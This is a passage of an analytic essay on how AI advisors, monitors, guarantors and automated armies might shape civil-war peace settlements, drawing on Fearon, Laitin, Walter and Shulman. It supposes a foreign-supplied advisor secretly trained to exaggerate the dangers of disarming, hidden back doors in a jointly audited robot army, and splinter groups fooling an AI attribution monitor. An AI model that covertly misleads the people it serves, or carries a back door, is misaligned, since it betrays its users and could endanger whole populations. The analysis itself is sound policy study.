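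An AI guarantor could defend the camps with armed drones. Few of the foreign government's soldiers would die, so more governments might offer this protection and keep it going for longer. It might also make the promise less believable. Britain's soldiers deterred attacks partly because an attack on the camps would have killed them and drawn Britain into the fighting. A government that lost 50 drones might just withdraw. There is also a risk that the disarmed fighters' enemies could get the monitor's records and use them to find and attack the fighters where they sleep.

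**Power-sharing.** Fearon and Laitin note that rebels have trouble checking whether a government is carrying out policies such as redistribution. An AI monitor with access to the treasury's accounts could report every month whether a region had received its share of taxes, and a guarantor could hold some of the money and pay it out automatically. This arrangement would have suited Sudan's 1972 agreement, which gave the South its own regional government and revenue. However, a government could cheat by hiding some of its accounts.

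Both sides in a civil war may accept a first election because each hopes to win it. Fearon and Laitin give Angola and Cambodia as examples. If good advisors on both sides agree that the rebels have only a 10 per cent chance of winning, the rebels may prefer to go back to war while they still have their weapons. An accurate forecast can therefore wreck a settlement that depended on both sides being hopeful, unless the loser will be safe. In Zimbabwe, black citizens made up 97 per cent of the population, so the white minority could foresee losing the election. But the settlement gave white citizens 20 per cent of the seats in the lower house, and many could also leave for Britain.

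AI could also help find out what ordinary people want from a settlement. The system that drafted statements for groups in Britain might draft a passage on amnesty that former enemies could accept. But people who live under an armed group may be afraid to give honest answers, and the group could submit thousands of answers in their names.

### Who would control an automated army?

Merging the two armies can protect both sides because soldiers may refuse to attack their own people. Under Sudan's 1972 agreement, northerners and southerners shared the southern command equally. If the government had ordered that command to attack southern towns, half of its soldiers would have had good reason to disobey or warn the towns. Robot soldiers would not have such loyalties unless someone designed them to.

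Carl Shulman discussed this danger in his interview with 80,000 Hours, mainly in the context of established democracies. He argued that once machines replace most soldiers and police, the constitution depends on the machines' loyalties. He thought the rival factions should jointly audit the principles that govern these systems, explore how they would act in a crisis, and approve them by a large supermajority. The machines would have to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Shulman said the issue did not really apply to the AI systems of the time, which could not run an army by themselves.

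For two sides ending a civil war, a jointly approved automated army could be better than one that mixes their soldiers. Human officers can change their minds, take bribes or retire, and foreign peacekeepers eventually leave. Walter notes that fighting soon resumed in Laos after the peacekeepers withdrew. An automated army could keep protecting both sides as long as its instructions stayed the same.

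It could also make a coup much easier. Fearon describes a coup as a gamble on a tipping process, in which the plotters strike quickly and hope that the rest of the army will join them. They usually can't bargain with the ruler first, because revealing the plot would ruin it. With human soldiers, the plotters need thousands of people to go along, but if every machine obeyed the same general, he would need to give only one order. A hidden back door would be just as dangerous. Instead of the thousands of its own people that each faction has inside a mixed army, a joint audit would leave it relying on a few engineers who may miss the flaw, and a rebel group that has spent ten years in the mountains may have no such engineers.

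Each faction's safety also depends on the voting rule. Suppose three factions hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the seats in a new parliament. If a two-thirds majority can change the army's instructions, the largest faction can join with either of the others to turn the army against the one left out. Protecting all three requires a threshold above 80 per cent, which gives each of them a veto. Any faction could then block an urgent fix to the instructions until it got something in return.

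Even machines that always followed the law would need someone to say what the law was. Shulman points out that in several Latin American crises, the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court was divided, and the army ended up choosing a side. Such a crisis is more likely in a country whose constitution is only a few months old. If the factions agreed that the machines should do nothing in such a crisis, the side with more hidden rifles would have the advantage.

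### Splinter groups

A peace deal between two states usually binds everyone who commands an army. But in a civil war, some fighters may lose their income or influence when their leaders sign a deal, and they can gain by making each side think the other has cheated.

Suppose the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rebel leaders plan to break a ceasefire. If they do, there is a 50 per cent chance of a bombing this month. If they don't, there is a 20 per cent chance that a splinter group will bomb something. After a bombing, the government should raise its estimate to about 22 per cent. If it would return to war at anything above 20 per cent, a bombing by the splinter group would restart the war.

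Now suppose an AI monitor correctly identifies who was responsible 90 per cent of the time. If it attributes the bombing to the splinter group, the government's estimate falls to 3 per cent and the ceasefire survives. If it attributes the bombing to the rebel leaders, the estimate rises to 71 per cent. The monitor would therefore prevent most of the wars that splinter groups could start, but it would wrongly attribute one in ten of the splinter group's bombings to the leaders. A splinter group would try to raise that share by using the leaders' weapons and radio codes. The leaders could also copy the splinter group's methods to hide an attack of their own.

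Advisors might help leaders prevent splits, for example by identifying which commanders would lose most from peace and offering them posts in the new army. But if commanders know that troublemakers get posts, more of them will threaten to leave. A guarantor that punished all rebels for one group's attack would make this worse, because it would give a few dozen people the power to end the peace.

### Advisors with foreign owners

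Two great powers might have advisors of similar quality, but a government and the rebels fighting it probably wouldn't. Either side might also rent its advisor from a foreign company. In Fearon's model, a government that AI makes more reliably strong is harder to trust, for the same reason that a rising state is. If the government in the example were weak only one year in 20 instead of one in five, armed rebels would accept a guarantor only if its annual chance of failing were below about 24 per cent, instead of 40 per cent.

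A foreign supplier could also decide the war by switching an advisor off. Fearon and Laitin read the histories of 30 randomly chosen conflicts and found that the arrival or loss of foreign support commonly ended them. Losing an advisor that planned an army's movements and supplies could have the same effect. If the government lost its advisor after a settlement, the rebels might see the kind of temporary government weakness that starts wars in Fearon's model.

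The supplier may also have its own interest in the war. If a neighbouring state provides the rebels' advisor and wants the war to keep its rival busy on another border, it could train the advisor to exaggerate the danger of disarming. The exaggeration would be hard to detect because disarming really is dangerous. The advisor would then be aligned with the neighbour rather than the rebels.

A foreign state's interests in a country can sometimes help to end its civil war. Walter thinks an outside state's promise to enforce a peace deal is believable only if that state has its own reasons to keep the promise, such as old colonial ties or investments. Such a state could supply both sides' advisors and threaten to withdraw them from whichever side broke the deal. But it could then read both sides' plans, and each side would have to trust it not to pass them on to the other.

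The factions could reduce their dependence by running freely available models on their own computers, where no supplier could switch them off remotely. These models might be less capable than the best ones abroad, and a government could still bomb the rebels' computers. A promise can also lapse when the person who made it loses power. The Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie personally guaranteed the safety of returning Sudanese rebels in 1972, but he was overthrown two years later. By Fearon's count, southern Sudan was at war again from 1983.
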